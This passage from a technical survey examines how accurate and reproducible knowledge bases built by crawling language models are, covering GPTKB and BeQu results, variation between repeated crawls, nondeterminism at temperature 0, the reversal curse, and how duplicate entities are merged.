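Subjects can be difficult for reasons other than low popularity. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists rare, domain-specific, cultural and time-dependent facts as areas where models keep failing. Giordano and Razniewski compared ten domains with 100 entities in each. All three models had their best F1 on events and their worst on persons. Five of the domains are below, with precision first and recall second.

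| Domain | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 85.7% / 39.6% | 66.4% / 37.1% | 58.2% / 10.1% |
| Scientific concepts | 84.3% / 29.1% | 59.8% / 35.7% | 52.7% / 6.1% |
| Works of art | 89.3% / 27.7% | 48.4% / 21.3% | 39.8% / 5.4% |
| Locations | 81.6% / 20.7% | 50.5% / 19.2% | 44.9% / 4.7% |
| Persons | 81.6% / 13.5% | 35.3% / 12.6% | 42.9% / 2.2% |

GPT-5.4's recall on persons is low partly because it left 32 of the 100 blank, possibly because safety training made it more likely to withhold answers. BeQu gives every entity equal weight and a blank has a recall of zero, so an average recall of 13.5% across all 100 persons implies about 20% (13.5% / 0.68) on the 68 that GPT-5.4 answered. If it had done as well on the other 32 at the same precision, its F1 for persons would have risen from 0.23 to about 0.32, level with its F1 for artifacts. Its recall on persons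 would still have been half its recall on events.

Reticence is therefore at most part of the explanation. It can't explain DeepSeek V3.2's 35.3% precision on persons, since that model wrote many triples that the passages didn't support. The judge found half of them neither supported nor contradicted, so some may be true but undocumented.

The people may also have been more obscure than the events. Giordano and Razniewski drew each domain's entities at random from Wikipedia without matching the domains for popularity, and Wikipedia has many articles on minor athletes and local politicians. A fair comparison would need people and events with similar numbers of page views.

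Asking GPT-5.4 single questions about the 32 people it left blank could show whether it lacked the facts or declined to give them. Li's results suggest the check is worthwhile. He found that refusals can lower measured knowledge by tens of percentage points in heavily safety-tuned models, and he treats his size estimates for those models as lower bounds.

Persons do much better in the audit of GPT-4.1's knowledge base, where Ghosh and colleagues used web snippets to check triples in seven domains.

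| Domain | False | Plausible | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 17.5% | 6.8% | 75.7% |
| Persons | 19.3% | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Organizations | 20.0% | 7.8% | 72.2% |
| Business | 23.0% | 8.1% | 68.9% |
| Science | 23.8% | 5.6% | 70.6% |
| Sports | 24.1% | 8.4% | 67.5% |
| Politics | 27.3% | 0% | 72.7% |

A likely reason for the difference is that the two projects chose people differently. BeQu took them from Wikipedia, whereas GPTKB v1.5 includes only people named in GPT-4.1's own output, usually in a fact about somebody or something else. GPT-4.1 was more likely to have information about those people.

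Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low scores for business and sports to numbers and facts that go out of date, which is a reasonable explanation. They also suggest that politics has no "plausible" triples because political discourse is polarized, but the sample may just have been tiny. Eight true triples and three false ones would give the reported 72.7% and 27.3%.

### Accuracy deep in a crawl

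The two GPTKB audits seem to disagree about whether accuracy falls as a crawl gets further from its starting point. In the GPT-4o-mini crawl, Hu and colleagues found that the share of entities that a web search could verify fell until it levelled off at about 70% in the tenth layer. Search snippets confirmed 38% of triples in the first five layers, but 31% over the whole crawl. In the GPT-4.1 crawl, the share of true triples stayed close to 75% at every depth, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that accuracy "does not degrade towards the tail". Yet in both crawls, a smaller share of entities in deeper layers were in Wikidata, and for GPT-4o-mini that share fell to just over 20%.

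GPT-4.1's accuracy could have declined modestly even though the measurements look flat. With 100 triples per layer, each layer's figure has a margin of error of about 8.5 points. A gradual drop of about eight points over the whole crawl would be hard to distinguish from no drop, and GPT-4o-mini's fall from 38% to 31% was no larger than that.

Depth is also a poor measure of popularity. It is the number of links from Vannevar Bush, so a little-known colleague of Bush's can come up before Kyoto, which is three links away. An entity missing from Wikidata isn't necessarily obscure either, because the model may use a different name for a well-known thing. In a sample of 2,000 of GPT-4o-mini's entities, 24% matched a Wikidata label exactly and another 6.5% matched only a similar one. These problems would make any trend harder to see, but they apply to both crawls, so they can't explain why the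 results differ.

Selective answering might explain it. GPT-4o-mini left half of the names in its crawl blank. An entity enters the knowledge base only if the model outputs its name and then a statement about it, so the obscure entities that remain are disproportionately ones covered by the model's knowledge. If GPT-4.1 is better at leaving unfamiliar names blank, its precision could stay level even as its knowledge of the names in its crawl declines. GPT-5.4 shows a similar pattern on BeQu, with much lower recall for unpopular entities but nearly the same precision. Comparing the share of blanks in each layer of both crawls would test this explanation. Guessable facts would also help keep precision up, since every entry must include what kind of thing its subject is.

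The difficulty of checking obscure facts should have the opposite effect. A judge has fewer web pages to draw on in the deeper layers, so it should confirm fewer true triples there. This could explain some of GPT-4o-mini's decline in accuracy, but not why GPT-4.1's accuracy stays flat. It probably isn't the main reason for GPT-4o-mini's unverifiable entities either. In samples of about 20,000 entities, web searches verified 80% of those from GPT-4o-mini, 95% from Llama 3.1 70B and 98% from GPT-4o. The search engine could evidently find most of what a stronger model named, so many of the entities it couldn't verify for GPT-4o-mini are probably inventions, like the model's numbered agents.

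A change in the mix of entities may also contribute. Hu and colleagues found that entity types became more diverse with depth, and that fictional characters were less verifiable than persons. For GPT-4.1, accuracy ranges only from 67.5% to 75.7% across the seven domains, so even a large shift between them would barely change the average.

Selective answering by a stronger model fits the evidence best, although nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the 75% describes only the statements GPT-4.1 made about obscure entities, not its overall knowledge of them. Hu and colleagues don't expect larger models alone to solve the problem. They think the long tail would start further out, but its starting point would be just as hard to identify.

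## How the facts change when the same request is repeated

The accuracy figures for each version of GPTKB come from a single crawl. A second crawl with the same model, prompt and settings would probably return about as many facts, but many of them would be different. Researchers have measured how much the answers to open requests change when the requests are repeated, but they have rarely checked whether the facts that change are the false ones.

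### Yield, wording and content

If a researcher asks a model twice for a list of entities connected with ancient Babylon, the second list can differ from the first in yield, wording or content. The yield changes if the list is longer or shorter, the wording changes if the same temple appears under another name, and the content changes if a king replaces the temple.

Giordano and Razniewski measure how much yield varies with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Ten crawls that average 1,670 entities with a standard deviation of 202 have a coefficient of 0.12. The coefficient depends only on how many entities each crawl returns, so two crawls that return the same number score 0 even if they have no entities in common.

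Jaccard overlap compares the entries of two lists $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap score is 1 if the lists contain exactly the same names and 0 if they share none. Changes in wording lower it as much as changes in content do.

The third measure, semantic match, is meant to discount wording. An embedding model turns every name into a vector, and a name counts as matched if the other list has one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. If $M_A$ names in $A$ have a match in $B$, and $M_B$ names in $B$ have a match in $A$, then

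$$\text{semantic match} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{M_A}{|A|} + \frac{M_B}{|B|}\right)$$

In a small example from Giordano and Razniewski, one run returns Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another returns Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. The yields are 3 and 2, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the coefficient of variation is 0.2. The lists contain four different names and share one, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.25. But the two temple names mean the same thing, so only Nebuchadnezzar has no match in the other list. Two of the three names in the first list and both names in the second have a match, which averages to a semantic match of 83.3%.

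When two lists of equal length have a Jaccard overlap of $J$, the share of each list that also appears in the other is $2J/(1+J)$. An overlap of 0.33, which Giordano and Razniewski describe as about a third of the elements matching, therefore means that about half the names in each list match.

### A hundred answers about Vannevar Bush

The first measurements come from GPT-4o-mini and are now dated. Hu and colleagues asked it 100 times for facts about Vannevar Bush, the starting subject of their crawl. Most answers fell into two groups by length. One group of 52 averaged 21 triples, with a standard deviation of 1, and the other group of 32 averaged 38 triples, with a standard deviation of 6. The software couldn't parse another 10 answers, and the paper doesn't account for the remaining six.

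Together, the 84 readable answers have a mean of about 27 triples and a coefficient of variation of about 0.33. The mean is misleading because few answers were near that length. GPTKB's own entry for Bush has 41 triples, so the crawl seems to have recorded one of the longer answers. A rerun would more likely have recorded about half as many triples.

The shorter answers were fairly similar to each other. They contained 1,116 triples but only 79 different ones, so each triple appeared in 14 of the 52 answers on average. The average overlap between answers was 0.67. Hu and colleagues consider this a lower bound because they counted only exact matches, and some answers paraphrased others. The figure excludes the longer answers, so it doesn't reflect the largest difference between runs.

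### Thirty repeated crawls

Giordano and Razniewski later repeated whole crawls with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They kept the crawls short by limiting each to a single topic: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* or the DAX 40, a German stock index. They ran ten crawls per topic, always from the same starting entity and at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from token choice.

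| Topic | Entities per crawl | Variation in yield | Exact overlap (Jaccard) | Semantic match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 1,670 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 61.3% |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 69.0% |

Giordano and Razniewski's results suggest that most of the variation is in content rather than wording, although they conclude that the knowledge is "consistent but variably expressed". By the formula above, about 50%, 58% and 68% of the names in one crawl appear in another with identical wording. Allowing for different wording raises these figures only to 58%, 61% and 69%. Of the 1,060 entities that appeared in the first Babylon crawl but not the second, only 152 had a close semantic match in the second.

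The 0.95 threshold is strict, so it may miss some paraphrases. Giordano and Razniewski therefore examined 20 entities that were in the first crawl but not the second. Five were in the second crawl under a slightly different name, such as "Marduk" instead of "God Marduk". Two appeared as plain values instead of entities. The other 13 were missing because the second crawl had not reached them. For ten of these, the second crawl lacked the entities that had led to them in the first, and for the other three it lacked the connecting fact.

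A crawl can therefore turn a small difference into a large one. If the model leaves out one name early, the crawl also loses every entity it could reach only through that name. The second crawl missed the Valley of the Kings this way.

Triples vary more than names do. The ten Babylon crawls produced 53,320 different triples, of which 32,461 appeared in only one crawl and 1,160 appeared in all ten. In an average crawl of 11,671 triples, 28% appeared in no other crawl and 10% appeared in all ten. Two triples count as the same only if their wording is identical, so these figures overstate how much the content changed.

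The number of triples about Hammurabi ranged from 14 in one crawl to 40 in another. The longer answer contained all 14 triples from the shorter one, so the two didn't conflict, but their Jaccard overlap was only 0.35. For the Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth, two crawls returned the same seven triples and the other eight crawls returned none.

Well-documented entities came up more reliably. For Babylon, exact overlap rose from 0.22 for entities absent from Wikidata to 0.51 for the quarter with the most Wikidata statements, and semantic match rose from 48.7% to 72.3%. The exact levels are doubtful, because Giordano and Razniewski describe comparing each group with the whole of another crawl. A quarter of one list can't have a Jaccard overlap much above 0.25 with a full list of similar length, so they must have calculated the 0.51 another way.

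The rise with popularity may also have less to do with memory than it seems, because a crawl can reach a famous king through many other entities and will probably find him even if several of those are missing. The trend also applies only to names, and the facts about a name can still differ between crawls. Two of the Babylon crawls shared only three triples about Hammurabi, although one had 33 and the other 17.

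### Changing the seed, temperature, language or model

Giordano and Razniewski then ran more Babylon crawls, changing one setting at a time.

| What they changed | Variation in yield | Exact overlap (Jaccard) | Semantic match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| Seed (the starting entity) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Language, with names translated into English | 0.90 | 0.06 | 28.1% |
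| Model | 0.43 | 0.27 | 49.7% |

Crawls from ten different seeds were as similar to each other as ten crawls from the same seed. Crawls at temperature 1, where the choice of tokens is random, were about as similar to each other as those at temperature 0. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore does almost nothing to make a knowledge base more reproducible.

Language made the largest difference. The number of entities ranged from 412 in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian, though the researchers stopped the Italian crawl and two others before they finished. Machine translation probably also lowered the overlap, because it can give the same entity several English names.

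The model may have much the same knowledge in each language but be less certain of it in some. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, tested five models on questions drawn from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. They asked each question ten times in the original language and ten times in translation, then compared the average answers. For about 90% of the questions, the averages were as close as those of correct answers in different languages, which suggests much of the disagreement between languages was noise. However, their questions were specific, and a crawl would also be affected by missed connections.

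The comparison between models covers only GPT-4.1-mini, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, the three whose crawls finished. Each ran twice, so three of the fifteen pairs of crawls compare a model with itself, which probably raises the average overlap a little. Even so, that average, 0.27, is not far below the 0.33 between reruns of GPT-4.1-mini. Comparing one crawl from each of two models would therefore exaggerate how much their knowledge differs.

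Web search doesn't make lists stable either. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to questions that call for a list. Two answers to the same question from the same service had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.60, and their first items differed 32% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the crawls, because search results can change and the lists averaged only about nine items.

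### Why temperature 0 does not ensure identical answers

The temperature $T$ affects how the network's score $z_i$ for each possible next token $i$ becomes a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, the token with the highest score gets nearly all the probability. At $T = 0$, the sampling program picks that token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. In practice, the scores can change slightly between requests.

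Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order changes. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in whatever order is efficient for that batch size. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can change the scores for yours.

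A common explanation is that a chip's parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for the computations that language models normally use to generate text, because processing the same batch again gives exactly the same numbers.

Rounding changes the chosen token only when the top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two runs diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%.

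Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often a Qwen model with half a billion parameters changed its highest-scoring next token when it processed a text in a batch of 32 rather than alone. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%, and all 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were closest. If each step had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 500-token answer would have about a 61% chance of at least one change, after which every later token could differ too.

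Thinking Machines sent a much larger Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words introducing Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

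When Thinking Machines replaced the software with a version that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds instead of 26. Using more precise numbers also helps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens with 32-bit numbers, but estimate that these need about twice the memory and computation of the usual 16-bit ones. People who use a commercial model usually can't choose either option.

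Batch effects probably explain much of the variation in the GPT-4.1-mini crawls, but Giordano and Razniewski did not trace its cause. OpenAI may have processed the requests on different hardware, which can also change the rounding.

Rounding should have less effect on facts that a model is sure of. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. BERT gave Rome and Florence nearly equal probabilities as Conti's birthplace, so rounding could change which city ranks first. But two ways of stating the same fact can also have nearly equal probabilities, as with Feynman's birthplace.

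### Whether unstable facts are false

Agreement between repeated answers is some evidence that a fact is correct, since a model that is guessing a birthday might give a different date each time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that earlier research on 265,000 answers found correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 between agreement and correctness. Correlations of that size leave room for many exceptions, so consistency alone doesn't show whether a fact is true or invented.

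Piratla and colleagues describe errors that stay the same when a question is repeated. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti, an organization with a Wikipedia page only in Hindi, was established. At temperature 0, it always answered 1986, but the correct year is 1992. At the default temperature, its answers averaged 1991.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4. When asked what year Lake Fucino was declared drained, it always answered 1870 at temperature 0, instead of 1878, while its answers at temperature 1 averaged 1875. The varied answers were closer to the truth on average, although many of them must have been wrong.

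Stable errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer, are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer at temperature 0 and in all 15 samples at temperature 0.5. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many stable errors, or slightly more. Checking whether an answer changes may therefore be less useful for finding errors in larger models, because a larger share of their errors are stable.

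Rewording a question doesn't reliably expose wrong answers. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), 5.24% of 23,170 observations were wrong but highly consistent under rewording. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave exactly the same wrong answer to all three variants of the question.

Reasoning can make wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using mathematics and multiple-choice questions. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to a question were the same rose in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51%. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on. Nobody has repeated the comparison with open requests for facts.

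The Valley of the Kings, a real place, is an example of an unstable truth. It was missing from the second Babylon crawl only because the crawl didn't reach it. Whether a model produces a fact it has stored can also depend on how the question is worded. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble with questions that asked for a fact in reverse, but were no worse at picking the right answer to those questions from a list. A model may therefore still recognize a fact that it omits under one wording.

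When a request is open-ended, true facts can also vary between answers because there are usually more of them than one answer includes. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala, a buffalo race, first every time, while Perplexity named the same three sports every time, none of them Kambala. A sport's absence from one system's answer doesn't show that another system made it up.

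Contradictions between runs are much stronger evidence of error than omissions are. If one run dates an organization's founding to 1986 and another to 1992, at least one date is wrong. If the second run gives no date, the first may still be right, so keeping only the facts that several runs share would discard some true ones.

The 1,160 triples found in all ten Babylon crawls are probably more accurate than the 32,461 found in only one, if only because well-documented facts are more likely both to recur and to be correct. Giordano and Razniewski did not measure accuracy, so the size of any difference is unknown.

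## Duplicates, contradictions and endless lists

The first GPTKB has five entries for one river: "Elbe", "Elbe River", "River Elbe", "river Elbe" and "The Elbe River". The crawl treated each name as a new subject and sent GPT-4o-mini a separate request about it, so the entries are effectively five answers to the same question. Hu and colleagues found that three of them give the river's length as 1,094 km and two give 1,091 km, a discrepancy that a reader who saw only one entry would not notice.

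### One thing with many names, many things with one name

The Elbe is a case of synonym duplication, in which one thing has several entries because the model uses several names for it. In GPTKB v1.5, Ghosh and colleagues found 112,000 subjects that GPT-4.1 had linked to another of their names through predicates such as "alsoKnownAs". They estimate that duplicates inflate the number of entities by at least 2%. The true figure must be higher, because this method misses duplicates that the model didn't link. In GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues found 2.32 million names for 1.59 million entities, so counting names would overstate the number of entities by about 45%. The eurozone has 365 members when counted by name and 30 after synonyms are merged. The actual number is 21, and the merged count is higher partly because GPTKB 2.0 distinguishes countries from their governments.

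Homonym confusion is the opposite error, in which different things share an entry because they share a name. One triple in GPTKB 2.0 lists *Munich*, the 2005 Steven Spielberg film, as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. A crawl that identifies entities by name alone would link this triple to the German city, making a true statement false. The film would also never get its own entry, because the crawl would already have processed the name "Munich".

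A type conflict arises when a knowledge base treats something as two different kinds of thing. GPTKB v1.5 has an entry for Alexander Hamilton, the character in the stage show *Hamilton*, and gives his spouse as Eliza Hamilton. When the crawl reached her name, GPT-4.1 described the historical woman, so the knowledge base has a fictional character married to a real person. Ghosh and colleagues found more than 4,000 family triples that cross between fiction and reality. Most are probably homonym confusion again, since the model received only a name and described the better-known person or character who has it. Other type conflicts arise because the model is inconsistent. Some "children" triples contain a child's name and others contain a number, so software that counts these triples could record one child for a parent of three.

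### Marriages in one direction

If A is married to B, then B is married to A, so a knowledge base should have a triple in each direction. In the first GPTKB, only 8,000 of 318,000 spouse triples (2.5%) have a counterpart. Similarly, only 6,000 of the 61,000 triples that name a parent company have a matching triple that names the subsidiary.

GPT-4.1 did better, but Ghosh and colleagues found counterparts for only 16% of its spouse triples and 23% of its sibling triples. Some counterparts may be missing because the crawl stopped before it reached the spouse, and others may exist under another version of a name.

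Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the missing counterparts of 100 spouse triples. It gave the right name in 9% of cases, returned nothing in 13% and made something up in the other 78%. At that rate, asking for every missing counterpart would raise the share of the original spouse triples with a counterpart from 16% to about 24%.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 "cannot judge relation symmetry", but their test measured whether it could recall a name, not whether it understood that marriage works both ways. Some of the questions may also have had no right answer, since about 19% of GPT-4.1's triples about people were false and some of the spouses it was asked about may have been invented.

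### The reversal curse

A better explanation is that language models learn facts in the order the training text states them. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains a model to predict the mother's name after the son's, but not the reverse, and few texts name her first.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse* and tested it by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time when the description had come first in training, but almost never when the name had come first. In the latter case, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

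Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. Its correct answers gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then gave GPT-4 each parent and asked for the child, it named the celebrity in only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. GPT-4 had already got all these pairs right in the other direction, so the usual comparison of 79% with 33% understates the gap. Training to protect privacy may have lowered the 33%, but base models without such training had the same weakness.

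GPT-4 had no trouble reversing a fact that was in its prompt, so the failure seems to be one of recall rather than logic. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this with controlled experiments. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions.

The gap is much smaller in current models for facts from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, answering without reasoning, recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed it. Reasoning reduced the difference from 9 points to 2. Many of these facts probably appear in the training data in both orders, so the results don't show that newer models can reverse a fact they have read in only one order.

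Experiments on newly taught facts suggest that language models can't infer the reverse of a fact they have learned. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) trained four Gemma and Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters on family relations between renamed people. Learning that Dana's parent is Bram did not teach the models that Bram's child is Dana. Special training data can help. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to raise a billion-parameter model's score on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, have less trouble with reversal but still fail.

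A model can also recognize a reversed answer that it can't produce. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, gave open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a parent's name and 64 possible children. They put each candidate into the phrase "[child]'s parent is" and measured how probable the parent's name was as the next words. The highest-scoring candidate was right for 87.9% of 512 parents, compared with about 74% when they scored the children's names in the requested direction and corrected for names that are common anyway. The better direction depends on which person is well known, and for famous parents, scoring the children's names worked better.

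Whenever a knowledge base contains (A, spouse, B), software can add (B, spouse, A) without querying the model again. This rule would copy false marriages along with true ones, and it needs reliable relation names. In GPTKB v1.5, the software that merged similar relations had combined "founder" with "founder of". This made founding look symmetric, so the rule would add false triples in which a company is the founder of a person.

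### When the queue never empties

Duplicates can also keep a crawl from ending. Each step takes one name out of the queue and adds however many unfamiliar names the answer contains. If $Q_t$ is the length of the queue after step $t$, and the next answer adds $m_t$ new names, then

$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t - 1 + m_t$$

The queue shrinks only when answers add fewer than one new name on average. On a limited topic this should happen eventually, because more of the names will have come up before. But if the program compares names letter by letter, every slight variation counts as new, gets its own request and can produce further variations.

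This seems to be what happened in the crawls about ancient Babylon that never finished. Giordano and Razniewski ran crawls in ten languages with GPT-4.1-mini, and stopped the Italian, German and French ones after 96 hours. The English crawls took about three hours. In Italian, the model went from "governo di Elam" (the government of Elam) to "governo di Elam durante il periodo babilonese" (the same government "during the Babylonian period"). Having a lot of training text doesn't explain the failures, since the Spanish and Russian crawls finished.

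The choice of model mattered even more. This table gives the averages for the English crawls about Babylon.

| Model | Finished | Running time | Entities | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 3 hours | 1,670 | 11,671 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 1 hour | 960 | 5,689 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 1 hour | 737 | 4,131 |
| Teuken 7B | No | 96 hours | 5,199 | 16,550 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 96 hours | 190,000 | 1.2 million |
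| Llama 4 Scout | No | 96 hours | 440,000 | 2.5 million |

Giordano and Razniewski describe most of the triples from Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 as hallucinated but give no precision figure. Llama 4 Scout invented Wikidata-style identifiers, such as "Q768509", and went off topic to Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. DeepSeek-R1 classified "section of Babylon" as a named entity. Teuken, a small model, often broke the required format and repeatedly added "-mu" to a king's name, creating a new entity each time.

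A crawl depends on empty answers to shorten its queue, but Llama 4 Scout rarely gives them, even for made-up names. Once such a model invents a name, it will probably write a list about it, and the list will contain more names. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1-mini finished in seven languages and failed in three.

### Merging during the crawl

The simplest repair is to merge duplicates after the crawl. For the people in the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues grouped entities by birth date and merged two if their names had an embedding similarity above 0.85 and 30% of their triples were identical. This can combine "John F. Kennedy" with "John Fitzgerald Kennedy", but only after the model has been queried about both. Merging also can't separate homonyms, because the model never received a separate request about the film *Munich*.

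GPTKB 2.0 therefore checks each name before it joins the queue. Every entity has an identifier, a main name, a one-sentence description and a list of aliases, and the procedure for finding and checking new ones has five steps:

1. GPT-5.1 receives an entity's name and description and returns triples. The description makes clear which Munich the request is about.
2. GPT-5-mini decides whether each object is a named entity, using the whole triple as context. "01099" is a postal code in a triple about a district of Dresden, but a band in a triple about one of its members.
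3. For each named entity, the program finds the five existing entities with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini reads the candidates' descriptions and the new triple, then picks a match, answers "none of the above" or says it is unsure. After a match, the new name becomes an alias.
4. If there is no match, GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new entity from its name and the triple.
5. The program now considers only entities with exactly the same name and selects the five with the most similar descriptions. GPT-5-mini compares these with the new description. If none matches, the entity gets its own identifier and joins the queue.

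In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) describe how step 3 turned "The Big Apple" into an alias of New York City. The name came from a triple that contrasted it with the Emerald City. Step 5 is for names that many entities share. GPTKB 2.0 has 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law", so a search by name alone could easily leave the right one out of the five candidates.

If the program checked "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same time, before either had an entry, it would create a separate entity for each. It therefore groups similar waiting names and normally processes one from each group at a time. It stops holding a name back once it has checked that name more than 50 times, because the entity probably has an entry by then. These delays help explain why this crawl took so much longer than the earlier ones.

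### How often the merging is right

Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases of each kind by hand.

| Decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Merged two mentions with the same name | 98% |
| Merged two different names | 91% |
| Kept two entities with the same name apart | 100% |
| Left no duplicate under a different name | 95% |

The duplicate check for the last row covered only the 20 most similar names, so it could have missed duplicates with very different names.

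A wrong merge usually does more harm than a missed one because it can make a true triple false, while a missed merge wastes requests and inflates the count. GPTKB 2.0 lists Eleonora Gonzaga as an influence on Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino. She was his mother, but the program merged her with a later Eleonora Gonzaga, who married Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622.

Hu and colleagues also built a smaller knowledge base without steps 4 and 5. Of 100 entities that should have been new, five were wrongly merged. For 22 of 100 merges, the knowledge base contained another duplicate of the merged entity, which they contrast with fewer than 5% for the full procedure. But a random merge is more likely to involve a frequently mentioned entity, which has had more chances to acquire duplicates. The figure for the full procedure comes from randomly chosen entities, most of which are mentioned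 only once. The extra steps probably help, but by less than the difference between the two figures.

Merging also keeps duplicates from filling up a capped crawl. In a test on Babylon, Hu and colleagues ran one crawl with merging and one without, stopping each at 2,700 entities. In the crawl with merging, 883 entities had several names each, 4,670 in total. The crawl without merging had reached only 447 of them.

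### Merging with smaller models

*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a website where anybody can run this kind of crawl on a chosen topic and model. The site shows the queue length during the run, so users can stop a runaway crawl early.

They tested it mainly with Llama 3.3 70B stating the facts and Qwen3.8-27B deciding on merges. One of the researchers checked a sample without seeing which system had made each decision, and found 78% of 61 merges correct, with a margin of error of about 11 points. This is clearly below GPTKB 2.0's accuracy. The smaller model is one likely reason, and a narrow topic contains many related names that are easy to confuse. One wrong merge combined "Sonnengott", German for "sun god", with the god Shamash.

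A cautious setting offers a candidate for merging only if its name is similar enough. It raised the share of correct merges from 73% to 87%, but a Babylon crawl ended with 1,104 entities, many of them duplicates, instead of 662. Merging is also slow. The standard Babylon crawl needed 2.32 model calls per triple, compared with 0.27 without merging, and took almost four and a half hours instead of 42 minutes.

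Merging should help crawls finish because a matched name never joins the queue, but the tests of GPTKB Studio don't show whether it does. Llama 3.3 70B finished its German and Italian crawls even without merging, so those languages don't cause runaway crawls by themselves. gpt-oss-120b had finished in an hour in the earlier study, but in these tests both versions were still running at the six-hour limit. Giordano and colleagues did not repeat the German and Italian crawls with GPT-4.1-mini, which had failed to finish them.

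### Errors that survive a merge

Merging duplicates corrects the number of entities and many of the links between them. It should also fill in some missing spouses, where the counterpart already exists under another name. It can't supply a counterpart that the model never stated, and it doesn't remove inventions. For example, "Agent 71" and "Agent 72" are different made-up characters, so even a perfect merging procedure would keep both.

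GPTKB 2.0 was rated more accurate than GPTKB v1.5, but merging may not be the reason. Hu and colleagues rated 94.5% of a sample of 200 triples true by hand, and an automatic judge with web search rated 92.8% of 1,000 true, compared with 75% for v1.5. But GPTKB 2.0 was built with GPT-5.1, a newer model than the GPT-4.1 used for v1.5, and the judge received a description of each subject along with the triple. Without the descriptions, it rated only 80% of the triples true, and the share rated false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. Withholding the descriptions makes the test unfairly hard, because they show which of several namesakes a triple is about. But GPT-5.1 wrote them, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they could bias the judge.

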